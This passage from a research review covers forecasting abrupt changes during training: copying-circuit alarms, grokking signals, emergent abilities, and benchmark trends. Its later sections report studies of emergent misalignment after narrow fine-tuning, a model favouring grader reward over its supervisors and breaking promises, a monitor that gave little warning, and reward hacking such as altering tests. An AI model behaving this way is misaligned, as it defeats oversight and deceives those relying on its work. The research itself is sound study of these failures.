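To measure false alarms, Howe used 15 networks that could never learn to copy. Howe trained ten "blocked" networks on a language without repeated passages, and the other five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms, but in this language the head was useful only for copying repeated passages.

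Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the next token depended partly on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head was useful whether or not anything repeated. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, as Howe had predicted. A precursor shows that one part of a circuit exists, but that part may have developed for another purpose.

The fix was to require that the same test show both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. Neither signal was reliable alone, because the improvement in copying also gave brief false alarms in two of the ten runs that later jumped. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked the ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

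Across all of Howe's experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of giving none.

### Runs the rule had never seen

Howe fixed every part of the forecasting rule in advance and then tested it three times on new runs:

| What changed | Forecast of the jump | Jumps inside the interval | False alarms |
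|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same kind | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step number | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The forecast for the third test is different because Howe had found that a fixed delay doesn't always work. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The first two tests had changed the networks and the data, but those changes had little effect on how long learning took.

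The proportion varied much less across runs than the number of steps did. In 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the jump, and half of the runs were between 82.5% and 86.5%. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the best estimate for the jump is therefore about step 5,950.

This proportional rule is more general but less precise. Its interval covers the whole range seen in the 80 runs, so an alarm at step 5,000 predicts a jump between steps 5,550 and 6,800. An interval that wide makes five successes out of five less impressive.

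Nobody knows why the figure is 84%. A lower learning rate should stretch all of training by a similar factor, which could explain why the proportion holds steady but not why it is 84%. Howe hypothesizes that the different things a model has to learn compete for the same weight updates.

### From small networks to public language models

Howe also checked that the previous-token head develops before copying in language models trained on ordinary text. In five versions of Pythia, the head was already well developed at 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could barely copy. Copying had improved sharply by the next checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 billion. The same order held in two generations of the OLMo models. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but could not copy.

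These results confirm the order of events, but we can't use them to test forecasts for individual runs. All five Pythia models had the same batch and context sizes and jumped at the same checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts. Public checkpoints are also often too sparse for such tests. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that induction and previous-token heads formed within about the first 2% of training in three models with roughly a billion active weights. One of them, OLMoE, has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens.

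Xu's results also give a reason not to monitor one particular head. The induction heads present when copying first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third, because some early heads changed function and new ones replaced them. Copying can also weaken. In the smallest Pythia model, the best induction head's score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

Howe says explicitly that the method forecasts only one named ability, whose precursor researchers already knew, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Most abilities that a developer might worry about have no known precursor. A developer of a very large model also has only one training run, with no blocked runs to compare it with.

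### Forecasts of grokking that failed

The requirements for lead times and false alarms came from Howe's earlier attempts to forecast grokking, which used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. In some of these runs, changes to training made grokking happen up to 100 times earlier or later.

A forecast that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out runs, or 60% of the delay, and raised no alarms in runs that had settled on the wrong kind of solution. But it lost most of that lead when Howe developed it on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with altered training. The signals that had prevented false alarms included the overall size of the weights, which the alterations changed. A simpler probe of what the network represented kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms.

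One remedy was to accept an alarm from the probe only when the weights were in a size range that earlier experiments had linked to grokking. With this restriction, the probe still gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs and missed none of them. Thresholds fitted to the data did not transfer between arithmetic and images in either direction. On arithmetic, no forecast kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never grokked showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump.

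The most promising signal came from the spectrum of the network's internal activity, needed no labelled examples, and had a lead of 34,200 steps in initial tests. But it failed altogether in a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance, giving false alarms on new runs that never grokked. It had mostly been detecting whether Howe had altered the training, rather than approaching grokking.

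### Other warning signals

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective, because researchers study a finished network, then trace its mechanism back through saved checkpoints. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception. Most other signals proposed in 2025 and 2026 have had weaker tests.

One study did report lead times and false alarms together. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed examples. They fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed over short periods, and raised an alarm when the fit became much worse than usual for that run. They tested three thresholds on new runs:

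| Error that triggers the alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times the usual level | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | |

A more sensitive alarm gives more warning and catches more grokking runs, but it also goes off in almost every run that never groks. The middle setting still gave false alarms half the time, and it caught no grokking runs on another set of seeds. The same signal scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it separated grokking runs from the rest, so a signal can score well on this measure and still make an unreliable alarm.

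Networks that grok also concentrate their internal activity in fewer directions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an entropy score, which is 1 when activity is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along one. In ten runs, the score fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before grokking. A formula based on the score forecast grokking an average of 12,370 steps ahead, but with a margin of 6,000 steps either way. The score also fell in networks of a simpler design that never grokked, so it would give false alarms for them.

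Another signal depends on how much the order of training examples matters. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updated a network on two batches in one order, repeated the updates in the other order, and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. In tasks with simple commands and nested brackets, this difference rose sharply beforehand in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked. Changes to training that increased the difference sped up grokking by about 32% on the commands and 50% on the brackets, so it may help cause grokking. But in slow runs it rose in the first tenth of training, which leaves a lot of time to act but, on its own, gives a poor idea of when grokking will happen.

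The bifurcation measure in Yang (2026), *Feature Lottery?*, is meant to show when a network's internal activity can first support separate clusters. Yang fits a simple clustering model to the activity and compares its precision, β, with a critical value:

β_c = 1/λ_max

Here λ_max is the variance of the activity along its most variable direction. When β exceeds β_c, a single merged cluster becomes unstable and can split.

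In experiments on image networks, the ratio β/β_c in altered runs diverged from that of a healthy run about eight epochs before cluster accuracy did. Yang ran only one seed per condition, chose the thresholds afterwards, and left the analysis of false alarms to future work. The divergence also didn't show whether an altered run would end with higher or lower accuracy than the healthy run. One ended at 25% and another at 70%, compared with 55% for the healthy run.

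In Yang's grokking experiments, which used three seeds per setting, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, including three without weight decay that had not grokked after 50,000 steps. The time to grok depended heavily on the strength of weight decay. Across six strengths, the average time rose from 8,900 steps at the strongest to about 147,000 at the weakest. Most of the information about timing therefore came from a training setting, as in Aoyama and colleagues' formula, and not from the warning signal.

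A monitor can raise few false alarms and still usually give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for emergent misalignment, in which a language model becomes broadly harmful after further training on narrow harmful data. The alarm went off when the predicted rate of misalignment passed 6%. False positives made up 2% of its readings, all in runs where the observed rate later passed 6%. In the 24 runs where both rates passed 6%, the alarm went off before the observed rate passed that threshold in four, at the same step in 16 and afterward in four, so the median lead time was zero.

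## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly with model size

Howe's alarms predict when a single network will improve during training. A separate debate is about abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. Each point on a graph of ability against size is a different model, usually fully trained, so a steep rise doesn't show how quickly any model learned.

### The original claim

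In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

One example was an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several factors of ten, then rose considerably at 13 billion weights. In another family, LaMDA, scores rose at 68 billion weights.

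The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different way of splitting numbers into digits may have helped.

Failure at every size tested so far can also wrongly suggest that larger models will fail. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. A PaLM model with 540 billion weights later did better than guessing without the changes they had suggested.

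### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps come mainly from harsh scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For ten tokens, this gives:

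| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

For a ten-token answer with independent errors, raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of getting the whole answer right from 11% to 60%. The earlier gain from 0.50 to 0.70 is barely visible, especially on a short test. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token has a 91% chance of getting every answer wrong on a test of 100 questions.

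Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. They rescored the same answers by edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance would predict. However, they had only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so their results can't rule out a real jump between the sizes they tested.

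They also looked at where other researchers had reported jumps. To find candidates on BIG-Bench, they used a score that divides a model family's total gain by its typical change from one size to the next:

emergence score = ±(y_max − y_min) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Here yᵢ is the result of the i-th smallest model, and the sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. If a scoring rule gives most of the small models a zero, the typical change is tiny and the emergence score is very high. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules produced possible jumps.

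In a hand-compiled list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% were measured with one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. This percentage would be weaker evidence that the jumps depend on the scoring rule if most tests used these two rules anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues found stronger evidence when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

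### What better scoring leaves unexplained

People often care about exact success. A user needs a program that runs, and an attacker needs every step of an intrusion to work. For both, a rise from 11% to 60% in exact success is a large practical change, even if accuracy per token improved smoothly. Scoring that gives partial credit can help researchers predict the change.

The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers fell with size while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that a lack of partial credit doesn't explain jumps on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to score. Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric accounts for some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous measures. They consider it an open question which of these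 reflect a real change in how a model works.

### Ability plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens, and ran checkpoints through 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

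On eight of the tests, results improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually as loss fell further.

The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct exam answer, so all-or-nothing marking didn't cause it. But the Brier score began to improve before the threshold. They argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task.

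The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA could partly reflect better-calibrated confidence rather than growing ability. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model's probabilities depend on which option is correct.

Loss falls both when a model is larger and when it trains for longer. An ability that seems to require a large model may therefore only require a low loss, which a smaller model can reach with more training. The figure of 2.2 is specific to the models in this work, because loss also depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

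### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most graphs of ability against model size show only one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in random seed.

At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. The most common result jumped at a particular size, but average accuracy rose more gradually. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also rose more gradually, apart from a step between two and three layers. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that can change smoothly.

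They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights. They gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, using 80 seeds, then trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every copy scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every copy scored around 25% or better.

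Because a copy can score 25% by guessing in the right format, this experiment is better evidence about learning the format than about knowledge. The copies' training loss did not split into two groups, so it did not indicate that some had learned the format and others hadn't.

In a third experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule. Extra layers made the networks apply one rule more consistently, but did not ensure that it was the intended rule.

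The small Pythia models that never learned to continue a repeated sequence are another example. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten versions at each of five sizes. All ten versions with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average. A difference in learning speed can look like a difference in ability because every model stops training at the same step. Some of the small models might have succeeded with more training, just as some people in the dot-motion task might have found the colour rule with more trials.

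Very small differences in a network's starting weights may change the outcome of training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10^−10 can have as much effect as choosing all of them again.

### Averages over people and over runs

Averaging over seeds can hide sudden jumps in individual runs, just as averaging over people hides jumps in individual learning. But researchers who study model size have usually made the opposite mistake of treating a single run at each size as typical.

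Suppose the chance that a run acquires a skill rises steadily over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With hundreds of runs at each size, the average success rate rises in a straight line. With one run per size, there is a 57% chance that all the models up to some size fail and all the larger ones succeed. The graph then shows a sharp threshold, although the chance of success has none. Another researcher who repeated the experiment could find the threshold at a different size.

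Backward learning curves have no equivalent for model size, because a small model doesn't grow into a large one. Models of different sizes are separate learners even when they share a random seed, because the seed produces unrelated starting weights at each size. The remedy is to train many models at each size and report the distribution of their results.

### A steady trend and a sudden gain in 2026

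Researchers often plot recent results against a model's release date instead of its size. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year.

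Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions, rose much more abruptly. The score compares how many actions a model needs on each level with how many people need the first time they play. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) lists the best verified scores as 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

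A smooth trend and a sudden gain are compatible because the two tests cover different ranges of difficulty. Suppose models could do every task up to their time horizon and none beyond it, and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. On a test containing only tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours, the score would stay at 0% for almost 11 months while the horizon grew from one hour to eight. It would then rise to 100% in the next 3.6 months. Real models sometimes succeed on tasks beyond their horizon and fail on tasks within it, so the actual rise would be less steep.

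The time horizon is also calculated from many tasks of very different lengths, so a sudden gain on a few of them barely changes it. Aggregate loss hides changes in individual skills in the same way. The games in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, were chosen so that people could solve them and existing models almost always failed.

How people run a model can also change its score without further training. On the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it selects, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. On a setup that preserves its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on this kind of setup.

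Zeng and colleagues achieved an even larger gain with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% when they had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They also replayed games with low scores and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the increase. But the model's weights did not change, so it already had much of the ability to play these games before they introduced this method.

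### How steady the trend is

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems fairly reliable, but the horizons themselves are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

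Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a fixed factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty increases with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Time horizons could therefore double steadily even if models improved faster or more slowly for a period.

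The growth rate has also increased. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI reports that several other measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

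METR's newer tests suggest that this warning is justified. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If a jump occurs because an answer counts only when every token is correct, researchers can measure accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones, and calculate how often the whole answer will be correct. But small errors in the forecast grow with the length of the answer. If the forecast is 0.97 per token and could be off by 0.02 either way, the predicted success rate for a 100-token answer is 4.8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 37%.

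Pretraining loss predicts performance well for abilities that improve steadily. In Du and colleagues' data, its rank correlation with results was −0.996 on a test of general knowledge but only about −0.80 on the MMLU exam questions, which models answer no better than chance until their loss reaches a threshold. Once researchers know the threshold, they can estimate which future models will cross it, but they can't locate it from the chance-level results of models that haven't reached it.

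Training many small models can reveal an ability before a typical model has it. In the addition task, a few runs succeeded at sizes where most still failed. But finding these early successes can take many runs. If 2% of runs succeed, ten runs will all fail 82% of the time. Fine-tuning could provide another early sign. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability in models otherwise too small to show it.

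Forecasts based on the time-horizon trend have a better record. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the original prediction. This is only a rough test because METR had added new and harder tasks in the meantime.

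The same approach would have failed on ARC-AGI-3. A straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted roughly 10% to 13% for early September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

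## Sudden changes of conduct during fine-tuning

Games and arithmetic tests measure what a model can do. Training can also change a model's conduct, meaning what it tends to do, such as whether it tells the truth or gives dangerous advice. Developers shape conduct mainly through fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller set of examples or tasks after pretraining.

### Conduct and goals

A change of conduct is only weak evidence of a change of goal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. During training, nobody could have told it apart from a program that sought the coin.

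To show a change of goal, researchers have to separate outcomes that normally occur together, such as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and see which one the behaviour leads to. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour leads to the same outcome in many different situations.

Højmark's team used this approach to test whether models pursue high marks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward a certain coding style, f, and company leaders who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The team then calculated

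grader gap = rate of f when graders reward f − rate of f when leaders prefer f

If one copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap trended upward over checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed near zero. In a late checkpoint, what the documents implied about the grader heavily influenced even whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor.

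This is better evidence about goals than a count of broken promises, because the model's behaviour changed with information about what earns reward. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their test doesn't distinguish the two. The test also compares only a few checkpoints, so it can't show whether the change was abrupt.

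### Emergent misalignment

The best-known unexpected change of conduct is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and found that it also gave malicious answers to some unrelated, harmless questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had failed to predict this result in a survey.

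In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect as insecure code by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Misalignment also appeared in reinforcement learning and increased as training went on. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment of the insecure-code model.

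Wang's team also found an internal feature that was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature therefore helps cause the malicious answers, but this doesn't show that the models have a malicious goal, since a feature that makes a model write like a fictional villain could have the same effect.

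Soligo and colleagues offer an explanation for why narrow training has such broad effects. They could teach a model to give bad answers only on the training topic, but they had to add a penalty during training. General misalignment reached a lower loss than this narrow misalignment and was less sensitive to disturbances. Their explanation resembles the efficiency theory of grokking, in which training favours the solution that achieves more with smaller weights.

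### The claim of a narrow window

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that broad misalignment appears over a narrow window of training steps, along with a sudden rotation inside the model. They froze the original weights and trained only a small added component called a LoRA adapter. In its simplest form, an adapter is two lists of numbers that multiply each other. This kind of multiplication caused the slow start and rapid rise in the dot-motion networks, so the adapter might contribute to a sudden change.

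To detect a rotation, researchers compare the direction in which the adapter has been moving with the direction in which it moves next. If v_t is one of its lists at step t, they calculate the cosine similarity of

v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t

The result is −1 if the list keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses direction. A sudden turn therefore appears as a spike.

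In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested both the change in behaviour and the rotation. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. The fine-tuning had three phases. Some runs used risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order.

The experiments reproduced emergent misalignment. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as training on risky advice began. This change was fast, but it doesn't count as abrupt because there was almost no plateau before it.

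The model also seemed to recover almost instantly, but mainly when the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With these longer answers, forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and a second phase of risky advice didn't bring it back. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the recovered model misaligned again. This may be because training on long answers changes a model's style on every question, whatever advice they contain, but the researchers did not test this.

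The rotation measure was also unreliable as an internal signature. It spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases it rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

This replication is too narrow to show that sharp transitions never happen. It used one model and mainly one dataset, though Rao and colleagues mention similar trends with medical advice. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight questions 50 times each and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A cut-off like this can make a steady decline in alignment look like a jump in misalignment, just as all-or-nothing marking can make gradual gains in ability look sudden. The results are stronger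 evidence against using the rotation as a warning, since one clear failure shows that it isn't dependable.

### Which bad traits come first

Some kinds of bad conduct may appear before others. The workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes tests of a 7-billion-weight model at every checkpoint as it was fine-tuned on flawed medical or mathematical data. With the medical data, hallucination (false statements presented as fact) rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did. Hallucination also rose with the mathematical data, but malicious answers did not.

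Hallucination would therefore have given a false alarm in mathematics. It is also close to what a model learns directly from flawed data, so an early rise may show only that the model is learning its training examples. The order is still useful evidence that malicious answers don't always appear at the start of fine-tuning, although they did in Rao's runs.

Changes inside a model can also be detectable when tests of its answers find nothing. In an exploratory experiment, two small Llama models were trained on medical data in which the share of bad advice varied from 5% to 100%. Training with a 5% share moved their internal activity 28% of the way to where it was with only bad advice, but tests of their answers found little until the share reached at least 50%. Wang's team at OpenAI similarly found that the toxic persona feature could rise with as little as 5% incorrect data, sometimes before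 their tests detected misalignment.

This gap is between doses of bad data, not between moments in training. Each dose produces a separate model, so the results don't show how many training steps ahead a warning would come. A general shift in activity is also a less specific warning sign than a rise in the toxic persona feature, because almost any change in the training data will shift a model's activity somewhat. Lead times have been measured for the trait-space monitor, but it usually gave no advance warning.

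### Predicting misalignment from the original model

It may be easier to predict which questions will draw misaligned answers than when in fine-tuning misalignment will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's internal activity on each test question and measured its distance from the average activity on the fine-tuning questions. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to the fine-tuning questions by this measure. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models' answers showed almost no such pattern (−0.07).

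These correlations look stronger than they would for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer that worked best. But the pattern held across many other layers. Rewriting advice in the training data as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data rather than a switch to an evil character. As evidence, they report that when they instructed the original models to behave maliciously, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. They also dispute Soligo and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned on different datasets share one internal direction for misalignment. Removing the direction found in a model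 trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%. Models may therefore share a direction only when their training datasets have a similar format.

Another predictor is how far the training data conflicts with what a model has already learned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the original model had favoured the true answers, the more misaligned it became. For mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% when the training data was mildly wrong to over 60% when it was most wrong.

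They also taught the model single false facts in two ways, by telling it to assert the fact or by describing a world in which the fact was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Content filters flagged almost none of either kind of data, and measurements of personality-like features in the original model did not predict which kind would cause more misalignment. The differences did track how strongly the model's internal activity still favoured the truth after fine-tuning, but nobody can measure that until the training is done.

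### How reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model might change the tests meant to check its program. Unlike emergent misalignment from bad advice, reward hacking can arise when developers are trying to train a model to do a task well.

There is a mathematical reason to expect reward hacking to take off after a delay. Suppose a problem is so hard that a model can score points only by cheating, and it cheats on a share p of its attempts. A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the others on the same problem and divides the difference by their standard deviation. If the model makes many attempts and the method's other details are left out, p grows at the rate

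dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

in suitable units of time. When p is small, training has few successful cheats to reinforce. Going from 1% to 10% takes 14.4 units, and going from 10% to 90% takes 10.7. If the model starts at 0.1%, it needs 57.8 units to reach 10%, but the rise to 90% still takes only 10.7. A rarer exploit therefore has a longer plateau before an equally fast rise.

Real training runs are less predictable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which models learned to program in environments with a known loophole. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point earlier, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Making more attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because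 it gives a model more chances to find the loophole.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how often a model solves each problem, hacks it or fails, and how success on one problem affects the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when a larger one would start hacking under eight new settings. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model. The simulator predicts when a model will typically start exploiting a known loophole, so it can't predict an exploit that no earlier run has found.

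How abrupt the onset is depends on the exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with a grader that gave extra points for an irrelevant feature. They dated the onset in 12 ways, using different thresholds, and took the most common answer. In training on following instructions, three features led to hacking:

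| Feature that earned extra points | Onset (step) | Range of the 12 dates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 115 to 161 | 1.09 |
| A particular layout | 301 | 301 to 443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 478 to 492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. It is above 1 if good answers had the feature more often. Features with a lower ratio took longer to exploit, perhaps because training for good answers discouraged them at first. This pattern comes from only six runs.

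Some of the paper's results suggest an abrupt onset, although it describes the onset as "gradual rather than abrupt". In four of the six runs that led to hacking, all 12 dates fell within 14 steps of each other. In every run except the one with the layout, use of the feature increased by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. A 100-step surge is abrupt after a wait of 478 steps, as in one run, but in another run hacking began at step 68, so the surge lasted longer than the wait.

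### What builds up before hacking

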